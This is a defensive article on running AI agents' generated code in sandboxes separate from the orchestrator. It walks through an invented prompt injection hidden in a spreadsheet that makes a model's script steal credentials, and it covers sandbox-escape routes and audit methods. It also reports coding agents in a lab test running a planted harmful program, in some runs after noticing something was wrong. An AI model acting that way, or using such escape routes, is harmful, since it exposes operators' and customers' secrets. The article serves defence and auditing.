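# Running untrusted code outside the agent orchestrator

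## What an agent platform runs and where it runs it

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in text and produces text. The program gives the model a set of tools, such as a web search or a database query, carries out the tool calls in the model's output, and feeds the results back until the task is done. On many platforms, one of those tools runs code that the model has just written. That code runs on a particular machine, under a particular user account, with certain files and passwords within reach. If an outsider has influenced the code, where it runs largely determines how much harm it can do.

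The orchestrator, which some vendors call the harness, is the program that runs this cycle. It calls the model, routes tool calls and keeps the session's state. The code interpreter is the tool that runs the model's code and returns the output. According to *PlanTwin* (2026), coding agents have largely converged on using a cloud model for reasoning and a local or containerised runtime for execution.

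### An invented example

In this invented example, a software firm sells a data-analysis agent to 200 customer organisations, whose employees upload spreadsheets and ask questions about them in plain English. The orchestrator runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers (packaged programs, each with its own view of the machine) across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes places containers in units called pods, and the orchestrator's pod holds four secrets.

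| Secret | What the orchestrator does with it | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Authorises calls to the model provider | Make calls on the firm's account |
| Database password | Loads and stores the sessions and results of all 200 customers | Read or change any customer's records |
| Vault token | Opens a separate store holding customers' OAuth tokens, which let the agent fetch files from customers' other services without their passwords | Act inside those services as the customer |
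| Kubernetes service-account token | Identifies the pod to the cluster's control interface | Anything the cluster permits that account to do |

In the platform's first version, the code interpreter starts Python in the orchestrator's own container, which was the quickest thing to build. Then a customer uploads a sales spreadsheet. One cell near the top contains instructions to the model, in white text on a white background. The platform can't tell whether the customer wrote them or received the file from a supplier and never noticed them.

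### One request through the agent loop

The customer asks which products are growing fastest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the example platform follows the same course:

1. The orchestrator assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new question.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and waits for a response.
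3. The response contains either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the code interpreter and supplies a short Python script that opens the spreadsheet and prints its first rows.
4. The orchestrator passes the script to the code interpreter, which runs it and collects the output.
5. The orchestrator appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the response contains a longer script, which totals sales by month and draws a chart.
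6. Once a response arrives with no tool call in it, the orchestrator shows that response to the customer and the turn ends.

A turn can be much longer than this. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

The model outputs tool calls, and an ordinary program executes them. Codex's shell tool, for instance, has fields for a command, a working directory and a timeout. The model's output fills in these fields, and Codex starts the process. The platform's builders therefore decide where that process starts, and they can change the location without changing the model.

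The most important part of the loop for security is that tool output goes back into the prompt. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, points out that data returned by any tool can influence which tool the agent uses next and with what arguments. In Codex this influence lasts because each request to the model contains the whole conversation, including earlier tool output, until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version. On the example platform, the hidden cell enters the prompt when the first script prints the rows, and it is still there when the model writes the second script.

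A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox, for example, restricts only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits. Anyone evaluating a platform therefore has to check whether the sandbox covers each tool that can run code.

### Why platforms run generated code at all

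The simplest reason for an agent to run code is calculation. A model can get a long sum wrong if it writes out the answer directly, but a few lines of Python will get it right. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* shows ChatGPT writing and running Python to answer a mathematical question, then doing the same with an uploaded file of customer sales to find the top products and plot the trends. The example platform runs code only for this kind of work.

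Other work needs file storage as well as computation. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* lists directories of documents too large for a single prompt, agent-generated reports and websites, and jobs that pause for human review and resume later. Software work needs both most of all, since an agent that repairs a program has to install the program's dependencies and run its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the code sandbox the most fundamental environment for agents and says that a surprising share of real deployments use the simple cycle of writing code, running it and returning the output.

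General code execution also means the builder doesn't have to foresee every task. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a standard Python interpreter, some scientific libraries and three tools for running terminal commands, editing files and signalling that the task is finished. The model installs or writes whatever else it needs. This flexibility makes the approach popular, but it also makes it hard to draw up a list of permitted operations.

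Some products don't need to let the model run code. OpenAI advises builders who need only a short response and no lasting workspace to call the model directly. A firm whose customers always want the same five reports could write five functions and let the model choose among them. The example platform could not do this, because its 200 customers lay out their spreadsheets differently and ask questions that nobody at the firm predicted. Even when the model can't issue commands, the product may still run its code later. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, covers Agentless, in which the model produces text and a conventional program parses it. Agentless still needs Docker, a widely used container system, to test proposed repairs, and those tests run the code that the model wrote.

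### Untrusted code and prompt injection

Untrusted code is code that someone other than the platform's operators could have influenced. This includes all code the model writes, even a script that adds up a column, because the model's output depends on everything in its prompt and the orchestrator cannot tell which sentence of the prompt produced which line of the script.

Attackers usually influence the model through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The spreadsheet cell is one example, and Podala Narasimha gives others from the running of computer systems, including a log line, a support ticket and a tool description. The paper's design assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later tool choice and argument, so "the model is not a security boundary". Training, careful instructions and input filters make misbehaviour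 less likely but don't rule it out. The paper reports no measured attack rates, so this is a design premise rather than a finding. It is the right premise for a platform with 200 customers, where an injection that works once in a thousand uploads will still succeed at some point.

NVIDIA reached a similar position after its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found a remote code execution (RCE) flaw in an AI-driven analytics pipeline. RCE means that an outsider can run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. The team concluded that generated code needs a sandbox because attackers can write prompts that get past filters. A code interpreter already runs whatever the model writes, so an outsider who can steer the model has most of what RCE requires. The remaining questions are whose machine runs the code and what else is on it. Co-location means that untrusted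 code shares a process, user, container, pod or machine with the orchestrator. In the example, it allows a spreadsheet cell to cause RCE in a place that also holds four secrets.

Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, supplies sandboxes for agents. Its *Code Execution* documentation warns that a buggy snippet on shared infrastructure can compromise the host, even without an attacker.

### What running code can reach

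The reach of a piece of code is everything it can read, write, call or contact. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. A few mechanisms determine how far that reach extends.

A process is a running program with its own memory. When one process starts another, the new one ordinarily runs as the same user, can open the same files and gets a copy of the first one's environment variables. These are named text values, and programs often keep passwords in them. The first version of the example platform runs its Python scripts this way, so a script can read any secrets the orchestrator keeps in its files or environment variables.

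The kernel is the core of the operating system. Every process depends on it to open files, send network traffic and start other processes.

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel presents a restricted view of the machine. Linux builds containers from namespaces, which give processes their own list of files, processes and network addresses, and cgroups, which cap their use of resources such as memory. It has no single object called a container, as StarWind's *Kubernetes Pod vs Container* explains. Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel. Podala Narasimha observes that one kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for a sandbox escape, in which code gains access to the host or to another environment that the sandbox was meant to keep it out of. Stronger barriers than ordinary containers exist, but they have drawbacks.

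Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod, the unit that Kubernetes schedules, as one or more containers that always run together on the same machine. The containers share a network address and a set of ports, can reach each other through "localhost" (the name a machine uses for itself), and can share disk volumes. Their other files stay separate. If the example firm moved its code interpreter into a second container in the orchestrator's pod, a script could no longer read the orchestrator's private files. It could still connect to any service the orchestrator offers on localhost, including one that the developers left without a password because they thought nothing else could reach it.

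According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every pod also gets a service account, which is an identity for software. By default, Kubernetes puts the token that proves this identity in a file in the pod. If the operators name no account, the pod gets a default one with almost no permissions, so the danger depends on what they have granted. An orchestrator that creates and deletes other pods needs permission to do so, and code that reads its token gets the same permission. Since version 1.22, the tokens have been short-lived and Kubernetes replaces them automatically. This limits how long a stolen copy works, but it does little against code that can keep reading the file. Operators can turn off the automatic token with one setting.

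Cloud providers offer a similar convenience through the metadata service, an internal address where software on a cloud machine can fetch information about that machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how an application obtains temporary credentials there for the role that operators have attached to the machine. These credentials need not be in any file or environment variable, so an engineer who searches a container for secrets may miss them. A script that can send a web request to that address may be able to collect them.

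### The rule

A sandbox is an execution environment with its own files, processes and network rules, built so that code inside it can reach little outside it. The rule for an agent platform follows from the previous points:

**Untrusted code runs only in an isolated sandbox, never in the orchestrator's pod.**

For the example platform, this changes one step of the loop. The orchestrator sends the Python script to a separate environment that contains the customer's spreadsheet and none of the four secrets. Agent Sandbox describes a typical form, in which a small server inside the sandbox accepts a command, runs it, and returns the output, any error messages and a code indicating success or failure. The model receives the same text as before. The hidden instructions may still take over the script, but the script finds only the customer's own spreadsheet.

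Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's agent service first put the session record, the orchestrator and the execution environment in a single container. File edits were direct, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. But generated code ran in the same container as credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude, Anthropic's model, to read its own environment. An attacker with the stolen tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered tokens with narrower permissions, but objected that this relies on a guess about what the model can't do with them, and the guess gets worse as models improve. Instead they moved the orchestrator out of the container and put the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them.

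Separating code execution from the orchestrator cut Anthropic's median wait for the first piece of a response by roughly 60%, because the model no longer had to wait for a container before starting. This is a vendor's figure for its own system, and a platform that already keeps containers running would gain less. The separation does add time to individual scripts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the overhead of checking a script and running it in a fresh container at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, about as long as the model takes to write the code. This delay is tolerable for someone waiting on a sales chart.

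Practice is looser than the rule. OpenAI's documentation describes running the orchestrator inside the sandbox as "convenient for prototypes", but notes that this puts the orchestrator and the untrusted code in the same compute boundary. Among the coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, several use Docker containers, Codex relies on restrictions built into the operating system, and mini-swe-agent runs commands as plain subprocesses. A developer who runs such a tool on a laptop mostly risks their own files, but the example firm risks the data of 200 organisations that never agreed to it.

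The rule is also meant for orchestrators that hold secrets. For laptops and automated build systems, where the host machine has the credentials worth protecting, Red Hat recommends putting the entire agent inside one sandbox and giving it no credentials. The orchestrator and the generated code then share an environment, but it contains no credentials for the code to steal.

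## How text from a stranger becomes code running in the orchestrator

The first version of the example platform runs its Python scripts in the orchestrator's container, next to the four secrets. Suppose a supplier prepared the sales spreadsheet, and the white text in its top cell is an instruction to make any script the model writes also collect passwords and send them to an outside address. The customer uploads the file without noticing the text.

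### From a spreadsheet cell to a running script

The hidden text enters the prompt with the first script's output. The sales figures and the instructions arrive together, as one stretch of text.

The model has no dependable way to separate instructions from the text it is given to process. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), explains that LLMs treat all input alike, so a model may act on a sentence in a document that it was only supposed to summarise. Its examples of harm are unwanted purchases and emails that an application sends or deletes without permission. It adds that the application must have the access to do such things. A code interpreter lets an application do most of what a program can do.

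The model now writes the second script. It totals the sales by month and draws the chart, as the customer wanted, and it has a few extra lines at the end. The orchestrator passes the whole script to the code interpreter, which starts Python.

When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks which user the process runs as and what that user may open. It has no record of who influenced the program's text. Because the script runs as the orchestrator's user, the extra lines work, and the supplier gets the passwords while the customer gets a correct chart. The only component that malfunctioned is the model, which followed the wrong sentence.

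### Why this counts as remote code execution

The example fairly clearly meets two parts of the definition of RCE, because the machine belongs to the firm and the code interpreter routinely runs code on it.

The supplier is an outsider with no account on the platform. The customer is also an outsider to the orchestrator's secrets. Customers may ask questions about their own spreadsheets, but they have no right to the records of the other 199 organisations. A dishonest customer wouldn't need a hidden cell, because they could openly ask for a script that prints the orchestrator's environment variables. Podala Narasimha's threat model for agents on Kubernetes includes a user who is allowed to make requests and tries to exceed their authority through the agent.

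It is more debatable whether the outsider chooses the code, because the model writes the script and the outsider only influences it. Some attempts will fail, but a successful one may need only a single line from the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes an attack in which a one-line script fetches a program from the internet and runs it. If the model on the example platform writes such a line, the outsider chooses everything that runs afterwards, with no further involvement from the model.

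### The reach of the code is the authority of its environment

More generally, code can do anything that the environment running it has permission to do, whatever the model intended.

Help Net Security covers an attack studied by the security company Adversa AI, in which four coding agents start helper programs listed in a project's own configuration files. The data a helper can reach depends on where it runs. On a developer's laptop, it can read the keys that log the developer in to other machines, their cloud credentials and the source code of their other projects. On a build server, which assembles and tests software automatically, it can reach the keys and certificates that the firm uses to release its products. The helper starts before the model does any reasoning, so the model's reasoning can't affect the result.

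The statement also covers accidents. If the model writes a clean-up script with the wrong folder name, the script deletes whatever the orchestrator's user is allowed to delete.

Checking code is not an adequate substitute for limiting its authority, though some builders rely on it. The orchestrator could, for example, reject any script that contains a forbidden command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it starts but cannot see or control what a subprocess does once it is running. Attackers often get around a list of approved commands by using an approved program to start a forbidden one. NVIDIA therefore recommends operating-system controls, which apply to every process in the sandbox however it started.

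### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in that directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the debugging file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

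Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's authority because the customer was running it, and the company's authority over the system directory. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the company's for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

Making the compiler block writes to particular directories or files doesn't solve the problem. Some users have a legitimate reason to put output in the system directory. Blocking only the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the output code was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission, so nobody could have found the error by reading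 that code alone. Similarly, a code interpreter in an agent platform can be harmless in a prototype and become dangerous when someone adds a database password to the container.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. But some programs turned out to need more than two, and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file couldn't supply one for it. The Morning Paper's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), which summarises a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, states that confused deputies are unavoidable in a system with ambient authority, where a program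 doesn't have to select which of its permissions it is using for a given action. Passwords in environment variables are much like ambient authority, since any code in the process can use them for any purpose.

The orchestrator is in the compiler's position. It acts for the customer, whose authority covers one spreadsheet, and for the firm, whose secrets cover all 200 customers. When it queries the database for a customer, it uses the firm's password, so it could return another customer's records. Podala Narasimha proposes that the agent present the customer's delegated authority along with its own, so that each tool permits only what both are allowed to do.

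This remedy works for tool calls because the orchestrator makes each request itself. It does not work for a script that can read the database password, because the script can bypass the orchestrator and connect to the database directly. Hardy also mentions this related problem, which he calls the Trojan horse, where a program gets the authority of whoever runs it. Tymshare's compiler was a trusted program that a customer misled with one file name, but on the example platform a stranger may have influenced any line of the script.

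A sandbox that holds only a copy of the customer's spreadsheet comes close to Hardy's solution, because the orchestrator decides what to hand over.

### Degrees of co-location

Several arrangements fall between the first version of the platform and a fully separate machine, and builders use all of them. The table compares what a hostile script could reach in each one. It assumes that the orchestrator gets the model API key and the database password from environment variables and reads the vault token from a private file. It also assumes that Kubernetes supplies its own token in the usual way, the firm has added no network rules, and the script doesn't exploit a flaw in the kernel or in the software that runs virtual machines. Kubernetes calls each machine in a cluster a node.

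| Where the script runs | Which of the four credentials it can reach | Files it can reach | Network addresses it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the orchestrator's process | All four, plus any customer OAuth tokens in memory | Every file the orchestrator can open | Every address the orchestrator can contact, including localhost, the database, the vault and the cluster's control interface |
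| Child process under the same user | All four | Every file the orchestrator can open | The same addresses as the orchestrator |
| Second container in the same pod | The Kubernetes token by default; the others only if the firm also gives them to this container or puts them on a shared volume | Its own, plus any volume that both containers use | The orchestrator's localhost and every address its pod can contact |
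| Separate pod on the same node | None; by default it has a token for an account with almost no permissions | Its own | Other pods, the database, the vault, the control interface and usually the internet, but not the orchestrator's localhost |
| Separate virtual machine | None | Its own | Whatever the firm's network lets that machine contact |

Code inside the orchestrator's process has the most access because it shares the process's memory. It can read other customers' active sessions and alter the running orchestrator.

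If a script runs in a child process, the orchestrator survives when the script crashes and can stop it if it never finishes, but the orchestrator's secrets are as exposed as before. A careful developer might remove the passwords from the child's environment variables, but on Linux a process can usually inspect other processes that belong to the same user, including their environment variables. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI that let an attacker steal a GitHub token from the parent process, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). Google had already fixed it. Running the child under a different user would protect the orchestrator's memory and private files, but the script would still be on the orchestrator's network.

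A separate pod has its own network address, its own files and, if the operators choose, its own service account. But Kubernetes lets pods contact each other unless operators add rules against it, so the script can still reach the database, although it has no password. The two pods also share the node's kernel, so the script could escape its sandbox through a kernel flaw and expose all four secrets.

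A virtual machine has its own kernel, which removes that route, but it doesn't protect secrets that the firm copies into it. If an engineer builds the machine from the orchestrator's image, with the same settings file, the script could read the database password. If the machine has a cloud role with wide permissions, the script could also use that role through the metadata service.

### Why a second container is only partial separation

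The second container separates the script from the orchestrator less fully than it seems to, because both containers share a pod. It is still safer than a child process, since the script can't read the orchestrator's environment variables or private files. It is also convenient to build, because Kubernetes starts and stops the two containers together and a shared volume makes it easy to pass a spreadsheet between them.

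The shared network address exposes the orchestrator's localhost services to the script. It also makes it hard for the firm to give the script stricter network rules than the orchestrator, because Kubernetes applies those rules to whole pods. A script in the orchestrator's pod therefore gets all the network access the orchestrator needs, although the two programs need very different rules. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's pod may contact the cluster's name service, a gateway for tool calls and one model provider, while a sandbox typically gets no access to outside addresses.

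A shared volume is optional, but most builders who choose this arrangement will want one. If the firm keeps every customer's uploads on the same volume, a script working for one customer can read the others' spreadsheets. Write access can be worse, because a script can then change any settings or program code that the orchestrator loads from that volume, and the changed code will run in the orchestrator's container.

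The containers also share the pod's service account, and by default both receive its token. Turning off automatic mounting removes the token from both, but engineers can then add it by hand to the orchestrator's container alone. This solves the token problem but neither of the other two.

Podala Narasimha advises against letting agents read the secrets stored in Kubernetes, run commands in other pods or issue tokens for other accounts, because each permission leads directly to greater privileges. If the example firm has granted any of them, a script that starts with only the Kubernetes token may obtain all four credentials.

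### "Code execution is a feature"

Some builders reply that none of this is a vulnerability, because the product is supposed to run code. NVIDIA agrees that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design. Vendors have used a similar argument to reject security reports. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic described a reported way to execute code through MCP as "expected", although OX Security researchers estimated that it affected 200,000 servers. Adversa AI says that Anthropic also rejected its report on coding agents as outside Anthropic's threat model. In VentureBeat's reading, Anthropic treats the user's decision to trust a project as the security boundary.

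That position has some merit for a tool on a developer's own laptop, because the developer chose the project, accepted the prompt and mainly put their own files at risk. But Help Net Security notes that the prompt defaults to "yes", and that no prompt appears when Claude Code runs on a build server.

The argument is much weaker for a hosted platform. The example firm sells Python analysis of a customer's own spreadsheet, which doesn't require access to other customers' records, and those customers never decided to trust the supplier's file. The firm can keep the feature and remove the access by running the script outside the orchestrator.

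The objection does help show what an assessor should look for. Any finding would concern what else is in the environment where the model-written code runs, and running such code is not a finding on its own. The assessor may have to discover the problem without a vulnerability database, because a vendor that considers the behaviour intended may never publish a warning or a patch.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

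A reader could also accept that the path exists but expect future models to close it by ignoring instructions in spreadsheets. The supplier's text would then still enter the prompt but have no effect.

*Exploit Brief*, published on July 8, 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, reports a test of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a harmful program to a copy of an ordinary open-source library, along with documentation that made running the program look like a routine part of a security check. They then asked each agent to test the library's security, and both agents ran the harmful program.

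The agents were working in opt-in modes that let them run many commands without asking. In these modes, an AI classifier checks whether each command is safe, and a person reviews only those it flags as risky. The example platform has less protection because it runs every script without any check.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote their injection for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, the two newer Claude models detected a problem, such as added files that did not belong to the original library, and ran the program anyway.

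The models did have some resistance. Claude Code detected and stopped a cruder injection from a different library, whose maintainer had added an instruction telling agents to delete its code. The AI Now researchers say they repeated their attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate, so their results can't show whether the newer models resisted more often than the older one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a different attack, in which the security company Tenet planted a fake bug report in an error-tracking service, succeeded against coding agents 85% of the time.

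The AI Now result has other limits. The Hacker News notes that the commands ran directly on the host, without a sandbox, and that nobody has reported the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers stopped once their program had run and did not try to gain further privileges.

They informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company's disclosure policy covers this kind of finding. ITPro asked both companies for comment for its article *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, but had received no response by publication.

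AI Now concludes that changes to the models can't fix the flaw, which is more than the demonstration shows. One injection that works on four models is good evidence that those models can't reliably judge what to run, but it doesn't establish what every later model will do.

A platform builder doesn't have to settle that question, because even a large improvement leaves a problem. Suppose a future model follows only one hidden instruction in 10,000. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits 1,000 files has a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%, chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker could do better by privately testing many versions on the same model and submitting only one that works. AI Now points out that an attacker can also learn from a model's responses which parts of an injection to change. A single success on the first version of the platform exposes the same four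 secrets.

Human approval is a poor substitute for separation here. NVIDIA warns that people who must approve many actions start approving them without looking. The example platform's users are sales and finance staff, most of whom could not judge a Python script even if they read it carefully.

Experts disagree about what the demonstration means for agents in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who accepts that a model update won't solve the problem but rejects the suggestion that this rules out AI for defensive security work. He blames the common practice of giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to a sensitive environment, with only a safety classifier as protection. He recommends separating the three and putting stronger controls on what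 runs. Mahammadli works for an AI company and gives no measurements to support his argument, but his description closely fits the first version of the example platform, except that the platform has no classifier.

AI Now is less confident in separation. Its researchers point to two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, disclosed in 2026, and warn that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox may be able to escape from it. They advise organisations with safety-critical operations not to let an agent read untrusted data if the agent can either run arbitrary code or reach a sensitive environment. The example firm can't follow all of that advice, because its product runs code on files from strangers. It can move the code away from the secrets, but it then depends on the sandbox to keep them apart.

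## Finding code execution inside an existing orchestrator

The example firm can't move untrusted code out of the orchestrator until it knows every place where such code runs. The code interpreter is the obvious place, but most agent platforms have others. Templates, formulas and plug-ins can also run text as code, and the developers who added them may never have thought of them as code execution.

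An auditor looks for paths that begin with text an outsider can influence and end at an operation that runs code. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) defines a vulnerable function similarly, as one that accepts a user's input, involves an LLM, and eventually executes code that came from the model or the user. For each path, the auditor should write down who can influence the text, which process runs the code, and what that process can reach.

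### What to search for

The search has to cover the firm's own code, its configuration files and the frameworks it has installed. An auditor with the source code can start with a plain text search. The last column of the table continues the invented example.

| Where code can run | What it looks like in code or configuration | What the example firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreters | A tool such as `PythonAstREPLTool`, or a setting such as `allow_code_execution=True` | The code interpreter it already knew about |
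| Calls that evaluate strings | `exec`, `eval`, `os.system`, `subprocess.run`, `pandas.eval` | A "custom column" feature that passes the model's formulas to `pandas.eval` |
| Template and expression engines | Code that builds a template from stored text instead of a fixed file; fields named "expression" or "condition" | Email reports with templates that customers write |
| User-defined components | A form or database column that holds source code; code that imports a module chosen at run time | None |
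| Local tool servers | An MCP entry that gives a `command` to start instead of a web address | A PDF converter that starts in the orchestrator's container |
| Saved objects | `pickle.load` and similar calls | A cache of earlier results, which only the orchestrator writes |
| Fallbacks | A check for the sandbox, followed by another way to run the code; modes named "unsafe", "local" or "internal" | None yet, because the first version has no sandbox |

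Code interpreters are the easiest to find, but a search of the firm's own files can still miss one. In CrewAI, an open-source Python framework for building groups of agents, developers could turn on code execution with a setting or add the interpreter to an agent directly, so an auditor had to look for both. Other products turn on code execution by default, so the firm's configuration may not mention it.

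String evaluation often has a less obvious name. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Langroid, another agent framework, that let an attacker get the model to put a harmful expression in a query plan. Langroid passed the expression to `pandas.eval`, a function in a data-analysis library, which could run arbitrary commands on the host. The paper also lists a flaw in vLLM, a program for serving models, in the part that reads tool calls from the model's response, so code can run on the model server before the orchestrator calls any tool.

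Template engines fill in the blanks in a piece of text, and many also evaluate expressions written into the template. If the firm writes "Dear {name}" and the customer supplies the name, the name is only data, but a customer who supplies the whole template may be supplying code. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of spacy-llm, a language-processing package in which a flaw of this kind allowed arbitrary code execution.

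An outsider can run code through user-defined components without influencing the model. Customers write small programs, and the platform stores the source and runs it later. An auditor who only follows the model's output will miss these components.

A local tool server raises two questions: who can change the entry that starts it, and what the server does with the arguments it receives. Anyone who can edit the entry's `command` field can choose which program runs. Shifat and colleagues describe two advisories for MCP deployments in which an attacker's text influenced the arguments in the model's tool call, and the server then passed those arguments into a system command. The example firm's PDF converter could have this flaw even though it isn't meant to run code.

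Some storage formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions as well as data, so loading a saved object can run code. The example firm's cache is fairly safe as long as only the orchestrator can write to it, but letting customers upload saved results would remove that protection.

### Tracing each match back to an outsider

A text search produces many harmless matches, such as a `subprocess.run` call that starts a fixed program with fixed arguments. The auditor has to find out which matches an outsider can influence.

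Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool that starts at calls such as `exec` and `eval` and traces back through their callers until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. One call chain it found, in the LangChain framework, runs from `create_csv_agent`, which builds an agent to answer questions about a spreadsheet file, through three other functions to `exec`. A developer at the example firm could easily have chosen `create_csv_agent` for its name without realising that it runs the model's output as Python.

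LLMSmith found 51 call chains across 11 frameworks, and the researchers could get arbitrary code execution from 44 of them. The chains averaged two to six calls, depending on the framework, so a person can trace most of them by hand. The tool had more trouble with implicit calls, where a framework invokes a function without naming it at that point in the code, and missed two of the eight implicit calls. A text search can miss them too. Running the platform and listing every process that starts while the agent handles a request also helps, although this won't reveal code that runs inside the orchestrator's own process.

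Two of the 51 chains were in Auto-GPT, an early agent program. The researchers counted neither as a vulnerability because Auto-GPT ran its Python in Docker containers, where the code had no access to the host's data or privileges. The auditor's notes on where the code runs are therefore as important as the chain.

Some suspected paths also don't work in practice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, argue that reading code can't establish whether an agent will ever reach a risky operation, or whether a permission check will stop it. Their tool maps candidate paths from an agent's inputs to its critical operations, then runs the agent in a controlled environment, with its normal defences on, to see which paths work. Across five popular coding agents, it produced an average of 14 candidate paths and 8.8 confirmed vulnerabilities per agent. On Langflow, a tool for building agents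 from connected components, it confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while an existing tool that only analyses code confirmed none. The researchers were evaluating their own tool, but the results support testing a suspected path before reporting it as proven.

An injection that rarely works can still succeed later, so failing to trigger a path in testing is weaker evidence than triggering it. The firm should still treat the path as open unless something other than the model blocks it.

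An outside assessor may have no source code to read. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with commercial applications, and found that some models invented plausible output for code that had never run. They therefore asked each application for results that a model can't easily guess, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value computed from it). They counted an application as able to run code if it answered at least two of three such questions correctly. An assessor can still use this test, though newer models are better at long calculations, so a hash is a safer choice than arithmetic. A correct answer shows that code ran but not where it ran, so the assessor still has to ask the vendor.

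### A silent fallback in CrewAI

Fallbacks are easy to overlook because the platform behaves normally until its sandbox fails. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, documented such a fallback in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (VU#221883, 2026).

CrewAI intended its code interpreter to run Python in a Docker container. In the *CodeInterpreterTool* documentation, CrewAI described running the code this way as "ensuring safety regardless of its content" and told developers to make sure Docker was running. But if the interpreter couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment that blocked a list of dangerous modules. The list left out `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call C functions, and a script could use it to escape the restrictions.

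CERT/CC's note covers four linked flaws. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability.

| Flaw | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | The interpreter switches to SandboxPython when it can't reach Docker | A script can call C functions and escape |
| CVE-2026-2287 | CrewAI doesn't properly check that Docker is still running | Code runs in the weaker environment after Docker stops |
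| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools don't check the web addresses they receive | The server fetches content from internal and cloud services for the attacker |
| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool that loads JSON data files doesn't check file paths | The attacker can read any file the server can read |

An attacker could start the attack with prompt injection. According to CERT/CC, exploiting the interpreter could let the attacker trigger the other flaws, and the file and web flaws could expose credentials. On hosts that used Docker, the attacker could bypass the sandbox, run code and read files. If the operators had chosen CrewAI's "unsafe" mode, the attacker got full remote code execution without needing a bypass.

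The last two flaws in the table are in tools that the orchestrator runs itself, so an audit that covers only the code interpreter would miss them. Moving the interpreter to another machine would not fix either flaw, because the orchestrator would still open the file or fetch the address with its own authority.

CERT/CC notified CrewAI on January 5, 2026. In its first response, CrewAI acknowledged the gap in the list and planned to add `ctypes` and related modules. It also promised clearer warnings and better documentation, and said it was evaluating a fail-closed option, which would refuse to run code when the sandbox is unavailable. It defended the fallback as documented behaviour and said users who needed strict isolation should keep Docker available.

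That defence has some merit, since a developer who read the documentation could have known about the fallback. But an operator can't guarantee that Docker will never stop, and CrewAI itself accepted that a silent switch could surprise people who expected a container. CrewAI also stated that the interpreter looked for Docker before every execution, while CERT/CC found that it did not properly check during operation. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because a failed check sends the code to the weaker environment however often the program checks.

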